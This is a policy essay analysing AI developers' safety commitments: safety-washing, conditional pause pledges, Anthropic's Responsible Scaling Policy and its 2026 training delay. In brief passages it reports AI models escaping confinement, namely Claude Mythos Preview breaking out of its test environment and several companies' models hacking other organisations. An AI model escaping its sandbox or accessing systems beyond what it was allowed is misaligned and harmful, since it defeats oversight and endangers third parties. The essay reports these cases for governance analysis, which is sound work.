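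Critics can stay angry and still treat an open admission more leniently than a cover-up. The example with firm and flexible developers illustrates the difference. Suppose firm developers openly announce 80 percent of their failures to keep a commitment, and flexible developers announce 40 percent. An open announcement lowers the observer's confidence that the developer is firm from 60 to 30 percent. Discovering a failure that the developer tried to hide lowers it from 60 to about 7 percent. On these invented figures, an open admission preserves much more trust than a discovered cover-up, but the developer is still trusted less than before.

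Anthropic's staff have already encountered this partial loss of trust. When Thomas wrote that version 3.0 "committed" the company to cover its internal models in future risk reports, Habryka objected to the word. He expected that if Anthropic later failed to cover them, somebody would tell him it had never been a commitment. The new reporting rule may be good, and Thomas may be sincere, but an outsider now wants to know what "committed" means before giving the company credit for the rule.

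#### When the admission comes

Research on hypocrisy suggests that an admission works best when it comes early. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2017) proposed that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal of virtue. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes their five online studies. In the first, 619 people read about characters in situations involving bad behaviour, such as cheating on an exam or doping in athletics. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they didn't know how that character had behaved. In the second, condemning bad behaviour improved a character's reputation more than claiming to behave well.

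That advantage reverses when the truth comes out. In the third study, people thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music after condemning the practice than of someone who downloaded it and lied about it. In the fourth, people judged "honest hypocrites", who condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves, no more harshly than those who did the same thing and said nothing about it. A final study found that admitting to a different, equally serious wrong did not help hypocrites, because it did not correct the false impression their condemnation had created.

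The characters in the study condemned other people's conduct but made no promises, so their hypocrisy differs from breaking a commitment. But an ambitious safety commitment can also signal virtue, and Anthropic's first policy said that other companies' recklessness would not excuse its own. The study's honest hypocrites admitted their failings when they condemned others, before they could benefit from a false impression. Anthropic took 29 months to correct the impression it had created that it would pause, and by then people had already chosen jobs and given support. The study is therefore better evidence for stating a commitment's limits clearly at the start than for admitting them at the end.

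A developer that does this may be penalized for it, though. An article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes research by Huppert and colleagues (2023), who found that people who admitted to a more nuanced position than "lying is wrong" could suffer more for it than hypocrites did. A developer that announced it would pause unless its competitors raced ahead might likewise have attracted less support in 2023 than one that simply said it would pause. This would help explain why Anthropic's summaries stayed unconditional for so long while the exception was in a footnote.

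## Commitments made without expecting to keep them, and safety-washing

A developer gets credit for an ambitious commitment when it announces it, and is penalized for breaking it only later, if at all. It therefore has a reason to make commitments it does not expect to keep. An executive who has already decided to ignore a commitment is lying when he announces it. But people also make commitments that they intend to keep and will probably break. Karnofsky helped develop safety frameworks in 2023 although he doubted that companies could meet the hardest security requirements if very powerful AI arrived soon. Whether someone in that position should commit anyway is a harder question, similar to one that moral philosophers have debated since the 1970s.

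### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) tell the story of Professor Procrastinate, a version of an earlier example by Holly Smith. An editor asks the professor to review a new book. The professor is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will never write it, only because he will keep putting it off, and that is the worst outcome. If he declines, the editor will find someone else, who will write an adequate review.

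Possibilists think he should accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), they hold that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts he can perform over his life, and the best series here includes accepting and then writing the review. Actualists compare what would actually happen after each choice. They think he should decline, because if he accepted, no one would write the review.

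The main objection to possibilism is that following it can bring about the worst outcome. If the professor accepts because he ought to, the book gets no review. The objection is stronger when the stakes are higher. Possibilists reply that he has a duty to accept and write, and a second, conditional duty to decline if he is not going to write. The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily. A diligent colleague would have a duty to accept, but the professor doesn't because he is lazy.

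As actualists, Jackson and Pargetter think the professor ought to decline the review, but they also think he ought to accept and write it. Although these duties seem to conflict, *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer that he can do everything he ought. If he did accept and write the review, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write it after accepting, so he would have had no duty to decline. To hold this position, they must reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

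Suppose a developer can commit either to pause when its safeguards fall short, or only to test its models and publish the results. It could pause, but its executives would refuse once a competitor came close. A possibilist would tell it to make the pause commitment and keep it. An actualist would tell it to commit only to testing, provided that a broken pause commitment does less good than a kept testing commitment. That condition is easy to miss because the professor's failure leaves nothing behind, whereas a developer that fails may still have done useful safety work. If that work makes the broken pause commitment better overall than the kept testing commitment, even after counting the damage from breaking its word, an actualist should favour the pause commitment even if the developer is certain to break it.

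Possibilism does not excuse a developer that makes the pause commitment and then keeps training, because it requires the developer to pause as well as to commit. Actualism excuses too much, because executives who would never make a serious sacrifice for safety could cite their own unwillingness as the reason for promising so little. Philosophers known as securitists limit this excuse by counting a fact about someone's future conduct only if that person cannot control it now. If a developer could now give an outside body the power to halt training, it cannot justify a modest promise by saying that its executives would refuse to halt training next year.

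The two views differ less about what an adviser should do. A possibilist can agree that the professor's friend should tell him to decline, because the friend also has to do the best she can, and she cannot make him write. Similarly, on either view, an employee who knows the executives would never pause might recommend the testing policy.

The professor is certain to fail, while a developer usually has some chance of success. *Probabilism* proposes a position between actualism and possibilism for agents whose future choices are still open. A developer could naturally apply this idea by weighing each outcome by its probability, as in the earlier comparison of K, B and M. But the developer's own decisions affect the probability that it will keep its word, so it cannot look that probability up as it would a weather forecast.

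### Promising against the evidence

This difference between deciding and forecasting is central to the philosopher Berislav Marušić's work. In *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), he asks how anyone can responsibly promise to do something when the evidence suggests a significant chance of failure. If a smoker who promises to quit expects to fail, her promise seems insincere. If she is sure she will succeed, she seems irrational, since most people in her position start smoking again. Either way, she risks misleading the person she promises.

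Marušić thinks she can avoid both charges because quitting is up to her. She can settle what she will do by weighing her reasons and deciding, without first predicting her own behaviour. She should still treat other people's failures as evidence of how hard quitting will be and how much she needs to prepare. In an interview with Marshall, in *Evidence, agency and bad faith*, he describes a marathon that allots places by lottery. A runner has an 80 percent chance of winning a place and, if she wins one, an 80 percent chance of running. A bookmaker would multiply these and put her chance of running at 64 percent. Marušić thinks the runner herself should treat the two figures differently. She has to plan around the lottery, but it makes no sense for her to decide to run on condition that she runs.

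A developer does not control its competitors, but they can only make pausing expensive, not prevent it. Competition is therefore a temptation to break a pause commitment, rather than something that takes the outcome out of the developer's control, as in a lottery. On Marušić's account, then, a developer could sincerely commit to pause even if it expected fierce competition. If it later said that competition had left it no choice, that would be close to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, the denial of one's own freedom. Other commitments do depend on outsiders. Keeping model weights safe from a foreign state depends partly on the thieves' skill, and lowering the risk from AI worldwide depends on what every developer does.

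But competitors can also change the reasons for pausing. Marušić defends people who have good reason to do something difficult and may be tempted not to. Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would make the world less safe implies that the reason has gone. A developer that could foresee reaching this conclusion had not decided to pause even if its competitors did not, and Marušić's argument does not make such a promise sincere. If Anthropic's leaders had decided in 2023 to pause even alone and later changed their minds, they were sincere when they committed. We cannot tell from their later reasoning whether they had made that decision.

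A company's will is also less unified than a runner's. The executives who make a commitment may leave before the company has to keep it, and new shareholders may want something else. A chief executive who promises that the company will pause in three years is partly making a decision and partly predicting what her successors will do.

*From Outside of Ethics*, a 2018 review of Marušić's book on the subject, raises the problem that a gambler who wants to quit would be wise to pay to have casinos ban him, but his best reason to pay is a belief that he will probably fail otherwise. Marušić answers that a ban makes quitting easier, which is reason enough. The reviewer thinks this is too weak, since a confident gambler could reasonably save the money and rely on willpower. Executives who feel sure of their own resolve might likewise see no need to let an outsider enforce a pause. So the confidence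 that makes a promise sincere can also make a developer less likely to keep it.

The reviewer also doubts that people can judge whether someone is trustworthy without looking at how reliable they have been. Marušić may be right about friends and spouses, but he accepts that a bookmaker should go by the evidence. A government planning for an AI catastrophe is in much the same position, and should estimate the chance that a developer will pause, however sincere its executives are.

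#### Promising only to try

A developer that doubts it can keep a commitment might promise only to do its best. Marušić finds such promises suspect and gives the example of someone promising to try to be faithful to a partner. *Promising to Try* (2015) sets out the dilemma behind his example. If trying includes resisting temptation, the promise is as hard to keep as a promise to be faithful, and if it doesn't, the promise offers the partner too little. In *What's wrong with promising to try?* (2017), Marušić adds that when success is entirely up to the person promising, a promise to try misrepresents a choice as something that circumstances might prevent.

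He allows that promising to try can make sense when something outside a person's control might interfere. A developer can therefore honestly commit to trying to stop state-backed thieves, who may succeed despite its best work. It should be more definite about testing its models before release, because nobody can force it to release an untested one. Wording such as "reasonable efforts" makes a commitment more modest, and readers can ask what the developer thinks might prevent it from doing more.

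### How to recognise safety-washing

Safety-washing means gaining from the appearance of safety work without a matching change in conduct. A developer can do this even with a commitment it fully keeps, by advertising a modest one as a great advance. Developers can also break commitments they made sincerely, which is not safety-washing. They may honestly overreach, doing the work but finding the goal harder than they expected, or their commitment may weaken as the people who cared about it leave or the costs rise.

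In 2025, Google withdrew its commitment not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. According to Wildeford, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel had already suggested in 2021 that Google was returning to national security work, and the company dismissed employees who protested against it. Wildeford allows that the change may have been justified. Even if it was, a company that keeps taking credit for a commitment it has stopped acting on is safety-washing, however sincere it was at the start.

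The public statements may be identical in all these cases, so the best evidence is what the developer does in the months after making the commitment.

| Evidence | Safety-washing | Honest overreach | Sincere commitment that weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Little new money from the start | New money, but less than the goal turns out to need | New money that later goes elsewhere |
| Staff | Nobody senior is responsible for the work | Senior staff run the work and report problems | Key people leave and the company does not replace them |
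| Internal deadlines | None, or none that managers enforce | Teams work towards them and miss some | Managers keep postponing them |
| Lobbying | The developer cites its commitment as a reason not to legislate | The developer accepts laws that require the same conduct | Its support fades as the costs become clear |

None of these signs is decisive. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team looks like safety-washing on the budget test, but the people who announced the work may have been sincere while those who controlled the chips were not. Anthropic's ASL-3 work looks less like safety-washing, because the company hired staff, put a senior officer in charge and changed its products. Its difficulties with the higher levels look more like overreach, although the late amendment about insiders is harder to explain that way.

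Lobbying is easy to misread because a developer can have good reasons to oppose a badly written bill. It is more telling when a developer opposes a law that would require exactly what it has already committed to do. If it says it will always let outsiders test its models, it should have little reason to oppose a law requiring that, unless it wants to remain free to stop. Anthropic's record is mixed, since it endorsed SB 53 but also promoted a federal bill whose leaked draft would have overridden state disclosure rules.

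Another useful sign of sincerity is whether a commitment costs the company money. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (Bau, 2026) compares two occasions when a developer held back a model. When OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019, Bau felt it was theatre because the company had nothing at stake. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had broken out of its test environment, so that defenders could prepare for attacks by similar models. Bau, who says he has always believed in Anthropic's approach, was impressed because the company was giving up revenue. But OpenAI could have been sincere in 2019, when it did not know how harmless GPT-2 would prove. A company that gives up revenue can also benefit commercially, because calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises how capable it is.

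### Which kind of commitment serves safety-washing better

An ambitious commitment attracts more admiration, so it is more useful to a developer that wants the appearance of safety, but only as long as nobody finds out. Suppose an ambitious commitment brings 10 units of goodwill and costs 30 if outsiders discover that it is empty, while a modest one brings 4 and is safe. The ambitious one is then the better tool for safety-washing when the chance of discovery, e, satisfies

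10 − 30e > 4,

which means that e must be below 20 percent. Corporate emissions targets were easily on the right side of that line, because the press covered only about 1 percent of the estimated failures. AI developers get more attention, but a cynical one could still make grand commitments about chips and weight security, which outsiders cannot inspect, and modest ones about anything a journalist can check.

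A modest commitment has the advantage that it can survive scrutiny. A developer that accurately describes its ordinary practice is hard to prosecute under a ban on misleading statements, and it may never have to explain an embarrassing withdrawal. If the public takes membership of a scheme as proof of good conduct, the scheme can protect its members for years.

#### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-studied example. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's main trade association introduced Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

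The programme contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that these governed how companies should manage safety and pollution but set no pollution targets. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste, for example, by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year. The association had never expelled a company for falling short, and a member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

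King and Lenox took companies' reported toxic emissions, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each plant with what its size and sector would predict. In 1990, companies in the programme were dirtier than others in their sectors, and over the next six years they improved more slowly than companies outside it. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen" by making companies look alike, so that outsiders can't pick out the worst.

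King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that Responsible Care made its members worse. The negative effect was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more fully. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and companies outside the programme improved faster after it began. The programme may have contributed to their faster improvement by drawing attention to them. But King and Lenox found no sign that it made members improve faster.

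Later research linked participation to more pollution but fewer accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. After trying to correct for which companies chose to join, it estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that participation prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. Another statistical method gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

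So Responsible Care was more than a public relations exercise, at least for accidents. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while gradual pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, a modest AI safety scheme may also work best on risks that already hurt developers, such as public embarrassment by a misbehaving model, and least well on those that fall on other people. The research cannot show whether a more ambitious programme would have done better, because the industry did not try one alongside it.

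#### The White House Accord as a substitute for law

The White House accord of September 2026 resembles Responsible Care in several ways. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The two-page accord deals mainly with how companies should organise their controls and audits, but one passage specifies a result. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the companies as committing to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". But each company decides which controls are good enough. According to Infosecurity Magazine, three of the signatories had recently disclosed such incidents, including four at Anthropic.

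The accord is stronger than the original Responsible Care because it requires an outside auditor or evaluator. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says effective self-regulation needs, above all, a way to punish members that do not comply. It also needs clear and impartial checks, often by third parties, and a forum for changing the rules. The accord has no penalties. It does provide for outside checks, though each company can choose its own evaluator, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

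King notes that the threat of government regulation can discipline members instead. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that prospect could serve as such a threat. Trump weakened the threat by telling reporters that the companies should police themselves. He also called the accord morally binding, but the companies have little reason to fear a law from a president who has resisted new rules.

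The accord could have replaced a law only if one was likely without it. Trump's opposition makes that doubtful at the federal level, and the accord did not repeal California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. It could still do harm if lawmakers who would have acted decide that the problem is already being handled. Within days of signing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. Outside evaluators could not yet have reported on how well the new controls worked. The lobbying test will be informative here because the signatories committed to these controls whether or not the law requires them. A company that later opposes a bill containing the same four layers of control will have difficulty explaining how its opposition is consistent with what it signed.

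### The defence of saying more than one does

*CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, 2013), an article about corporate social responsibility, argues that critics are too hard on companies that don't fully live up to what they say. Most writing on the subject treats a gap between talk and action as a defect to remove. The article argues that the gap can lead to improvement, even if the company never closes it completely, because talking is itself a form of action. Managers who describe the company as it ought to be raise expectations among staff and customers, and give employees an argument to use when a decision falls short. If companies could speak only about what they had already achieved, they would say less and have less to live up to.

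Anthropic's jailbreak work fits this argument well, because it began with a public standard that the company could not yet meet. But the defence works only if people inside the company hear the talk and can act on it, and if they and outsiders are free to point out the gap between what the company says and what it does. It also requires the company to make clear that an aspiration is an aspiration, which Anthropic does in its Frontier Safety Roadmap but did not do with its 2023 pause commitment.

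Talk can also make people stop pressing for action. A commenter on Wildeford's essay argues that voluntary commitments could be counterproductive for AI because the technology moves too fast for society to spend any time with a false sense of safety.

The political theorist Jon Elster offers a defence that does not require good intentions. He writes of the "civilising force of hypocrisy" in public debate. A speaker who wants something for himself usually has to argue for it in terms of the common good. Once he has appealed to a principle, he cannot easily drop it when it works against him, because he would look like an opportunist. He also has to avoid a principle that matches his interests too neatly, because his audience would notice. He may therefore end up supporting something a little fairer than he wanted, and later have to stand by it.

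An AI developer that wants light regulation has to argue that it can be trusted to police itself. To be convincing, it may have to accept some inconvenient check, such as outside evaluators, and its critics can then hold it to that, as Balesni tried to do with Altman's pledge at OpenAI. The fear of looking hypocritical restrains a developer only if its audience remembers what it said and can see what it does, and if the developer will need that audience's approval again. The developer must also stand to lose something significant by changing its principles, since otherwise it can escape the restraint by rewriting its policy and explaining why.

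The two defences depend on opposite responses from critics. Aspirational talk works only if critics tolerate a gap between words and actions for a while, but Elster's hypocrite changes only if they refuse to. Critics can do some of both by being patient with a developer that has missed its goal but is still adding money and staff, and much less patient once the work stops. Bau similarly argues for holding idealists to their ideals and celebrating when they live up to them.

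Responsible Care later gave some support to this more hopeful view. King reports that the chemical industry at first resisted the research showing how little members had improved, then changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and began disciplining companies that did not comply. He thinks these changes helped, and cites evidence that members became more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. However, he is describing the effects of his own research. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' emissions did not fall faster relative to those of other plants after outside certification began in 2005. Certification started about 16 years after the industry adopted the codes, a far longer period than Anthropic's pause commitment lasted.

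## Conditional, short-term and non-binding commitments as a way out of the choice

A developer that doubts it can keep an ambitious commitment has options besides making it anyway or promising very little. It can bind itself to the part it is sure of and publish the rest as goals. It can agree to a demanding measure on condition that its rivals take it too. Or it can take one demanding step that will be over within weeks, before circumstances have much time to change. Anthropic tried all of these in 2026.

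### Firm minimums and public goals

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to Williams and Freund, the industry-wide recommendations include RAND Security Level 4, a standard for protecting model weights from theft by state-backed attackers. Under the recommendations, developers whose models reach certain capability thresholds should also argue convincingly that these models do not make a catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic says it will promote the recommendations, but it does not commit to following them if other developers do not.

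Anthropic's unilateral commitments require less. It will keep the ASL-3 protections and describe the abilities and monitoring of any model that could carry out high-stakes sabotage, for example by interfering with the training of its successors. Once a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, Anthropic will also pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. But those goals are not binding, so this commits Anthropic only to working towards targets it is free to change.

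To make up for what it removed, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it estimates how much risk its models pose overall and how much they add to existing risk, and explains why it is continuing. The reports cover every public model, and any internal model that Anthropic thinks could pose significantly more risk than the public ones. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its models add little to existing risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The policy requires outside review of a report only if Anthropic has heavily redacted it and the model could do the work of large, top-tier research teams.

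Karnofsky's main argument for this arrangement is that it removes the old policy's pressure to understate risk. Anthropic only has to state the level of risk in a Risk Report, whatever it is. The drawback is that Anthropic can report a high risk and carry on. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would provoke as strong a reaction as releasing a model in defiance of a pause commitment.

Mowshowitz, blogging as thezvi, complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one. He still values the reports, and wrote in December that those from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google, often contain embarrassing or alarming admissions. But he worries that a company acting in bad faith could satisfy any rule that required a report. Karnofsky concedes that the policy does not force Anthropic's reports to be good. He relies on employees to take them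 seriously and on outsiders to compare different companies' reports.

#### Progress on the Roadmap

Anthropic has met at least two of the Roadmap's goals. Its *Previous goals* (2026) lists the goal on testing its own safeguards as completed almost three months early. The company had completed another goal, launching "moonshot" research into extreme security, on 2 April. *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says it did this by selecting two projects and beginning work on them. Anthropic therefore did what it said it would, but starting a project doesn't make the weights any safer. A goal to reach a stated level of security would have been a harder test. Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had met the two goals.

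The Roadmap makes it difficult for a goal to disappear unnoticed, as nearly a third of the 2020 corporate emissions targets did. Anthropic logs changes to the Roadmap and archives goals it has completed or meaningfully modified. However, it redacts parts of the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers. Its full-time employees, board and Trust can see the whole text, and only they could object if Anthropic weakened a goal in a redacted passage.

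A company could abuse this design by recommending strict standards that it expects nobody to adopt, so that it looks ambitious while its own commitments remain modest. It could also fill its roadmap with goals that only require starting work. The best protection is to judge the company on its unilateral commitments and on the completed goals that required a result. By that standard, version 3.0 was an ambitious document that made modest commitments, though the Risk Reports went further than other developers' reporting at the time. Anthropic has kept the same structure through *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

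### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic says it can't follow its recommendations for the whole industry on its own. A conditional commitment is supposed to solve this problem, because a developer that agrees to hold back only if its rivals do cannot fall behind by keeping its word.

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to hold back a dangerous model or race ahead with it. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

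| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If A commits to hold back unconditionally, B races and A gets 0.

Now suppose each commits to hold back if the other does, and each can see what the other is doing. B can no longer get 4, because A will race if B does. B has to choose between 3 and 1, so it holds back. A risks nothing by making the offer, because if B refuses, both race and A gets the same 1 as before.

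The arrangement can survive some cheating. Suppose B could secretly race and go unnoticed with probability u. It would get 4 if it succeeded and 1 if A found out and raced too, so cheating would pay when

4u + 1(1 − u) > 3,

which means that u must be above two thirds. In this example, inspectors who catch more than one cheat in three are enough to keep both developers honest. They would have to catch the cheat early, though, because A gains little from learning that B has already finished training its model.

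The commitment fails if B has different preferences. Suppose B is a few months behind and thinks a joint halt would leave it in second place permanently. Its payoff when both hold back is then 0 instead of 3, and the other payoffs stay the same. B now prefers a race, which gives it 1, to mutual restraint. It will refuse whatever A offers, so A's commitment never comes into force. A behaves as it would have without the commitment, but can still advertise it.

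A developer that knows its rival will refuse can therefore make its conditional commitment as ambitious as it likes. In June, Tech Trenches accused Anthropic of this, calling its pledge to slow down if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept". Adding rivals makes the problem worse, since a single refusal releases everyone from the commitment.

#### Why Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma

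Karnofsky thinks today's race does not fit the prisoner's dilemma. He says some companies not far behind the leaders, which he doesn't name, would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments into acting. A developer may be unable for a long time to show that its models are either safe or dangerous. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a company that paused then would look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and hire. He adds that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a joint pause, so a company that pauses alone and falls behind may make one less likely.

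These are good reasons against an unconditional pause, but they don't rule out a prisoner's dilemma. In the original table, B also sees A's restraint as an opportunity, because B can get 4 by racing while A holds back. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if B would accept a deal in which both held back. Karnofsky says he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, which suggests he believes some companies would refuse such a deal, but the behaviour he predicts is consistent with either set of payoffs. He also acknowledged in February that the situation could change.

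On 30 November OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every leading developer to commit to the same. Tech Trenches points out that the statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. OpenAI gave up little by making it, so it does not show what limits the company would accept. A rival could find out by proposing a specific limit with inspections.

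It isn't clear what Anthropic would accept either. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits and because he thinks it can be made safe. A pause that every country joined would remove only the first objection. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would not, Anthropic would be committing to join a pause while hoping it never had to.

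#### What happens when nobody knows

If A could see everything B did, it would make no difference whether A agreed to hold back unless B raced, or to race unless B held back. When A is unsure what B is doing, the default matters a great deal. Anthropic's old policy kept the safeguards in place unless a competitor's conduct triggered the escape clause. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic continues development when the evidence about its competitors is unclear, unless it has a significant lead.

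Karnofsky defends the new default on the grounds that developers know little about each other's safeguards and unreleased models. A commitment to pause without proof of what competitors were doing could force Anthropic into a damaging step that nobody thought wise. But the new default also gives a developer a reason not to search thoroughly for evidence that its rivals are being careful. Anthropic has tried to limit this. If it goes ahead with a high-risk system, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. A stronger commitment would specify which rivals count and what evidence is enough, and would let an outsider judge whether the condition had been met.

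### The announcements of 30 November 2026

In an essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would stop developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for an initial 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better successor. Meanwhile, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models, with an exemption for alignment, security and other safety research. Amodei called the wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen it.

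Anthropic had also moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Tech Trenches describes the release pause as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic's programs for detecting misuse improve. Customers could still buy two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released on 9 November.

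A short delay is much easier to keep than a standing commitment to pause. Executives planning six weeks ahead know roughly what their competitors are doing, how much money the company has and who will be in charge. But a short delay gives the public no assurance about the next model. The developer can also choose a moment when waiting does it little harm, or announce a delay that would have happened anyway. Anthropic said it would extend this delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but it alone decides what counts as satisfactory.

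#### Whether anyone can check

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when pretraining begins, so Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay. The 14-day wait is even harder to check, because staff can use the new model for safety research from the first day and the company decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, could count as either. Amodei wrote that an evaluator could judge such cases, but according to Tech Trenches he did not say that anyone would check the 14 days or publish a log of how staff used the model.

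Anthropic partly answers the first objection by disclosing the delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The METR evaluators already working inside the company could help with the second if Anthropic showed them its usage logs and let them report violations. But Mowshowitz thinks AI companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. For now, the public has to take Anthropic's word for the 14 days.

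#### Whether 14 days is enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he is nearly speechless at how inadequate the 14-day wait is. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it, and no progress happens during the waits, the total gain is 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks six generations may be a gross overestimate. He also objects to the longer wait being conditional, because he believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do.

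Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more positive about the wait, although he estimates a smaller effect. He works at the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might advance. In the project's model, applying Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay these milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures are medians from very wide ranges, and the estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

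Lifland calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. But this does little to answer Häggström, since Lifland also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Anthropic has done a small amount of good compared with not waiting at all, which is Lifland's comparison, but far too little compared with stopping, which is Häggström's. A longer wait under the same rule would still fall short of stopping.

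The six-week delay to pretraining does even less to hold back dangerous capabilities. According to Lifland's project, it postpones them by an estimated two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Other research continues during the delay, so Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress. Even if the delay is as large a sacrifice for Anthropic as Amodei said, it gives the world very little extra time.

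The main purpose of the delay, however, was to let Anthropic protect its weights better and improve its models' alignment, not to buy time for the world. Anthropic says it moved more staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is the company's own count, and it could include many trivial flaws. Still, a delay that makes theft of the weights less likely may be worth more than the two or three days suggest. A useful test in January would be whether Anthropic can point to a protection it lacked in November.

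### Why a developer without a pause commitment delayed training

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February and announced a delay to training nine months later. The delay counts against the claim that only a binding commitment will make a developer slow down. It fits Karnofsky's view that a company should be free to pause when it sees good reason, without having promised to do so at a particular threshold. How much it supports his view depends on why Anthropic chose to delay.

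The summer's incidents are an obvious possible reason for the delay. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that, between July and September, companies disclosed that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had hacked into other organisations. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. If he is right, the delay was not a response to a particular emergency, but the incidents may still have persuaded him that the company needed more time. They can't explain everything, though. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before any of these disclosures.

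*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also describes growing public pressure for restrictions as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. Amodei's essay was partly a set of proposals for lawmakers, and showing that Anthropic already did some of what he recommended helped his case. But a company responding mainly to public pressure would probably have publicised the delay at once. Anthropic first mentioned it in October, among the risks in its prospectus, and made a public case for it only five weeks later.

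Tech Trenches suspects that the stock market listing had more to do with it. It says Anthropic's warnings about AI this year have all come close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits that it can't prove anyone timed them. Anthropic's frequent launches make this pattern weaker evidence. The company released new models in September and November, so almost anything Amodei published that autumn would have come within a few weeks of a launch. The listing also gave Anthropic a reason not to delay, since the company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. But a stolen model would be a disaster for a newly listed company, so Anthropic also had a commercial reason to improve security first.

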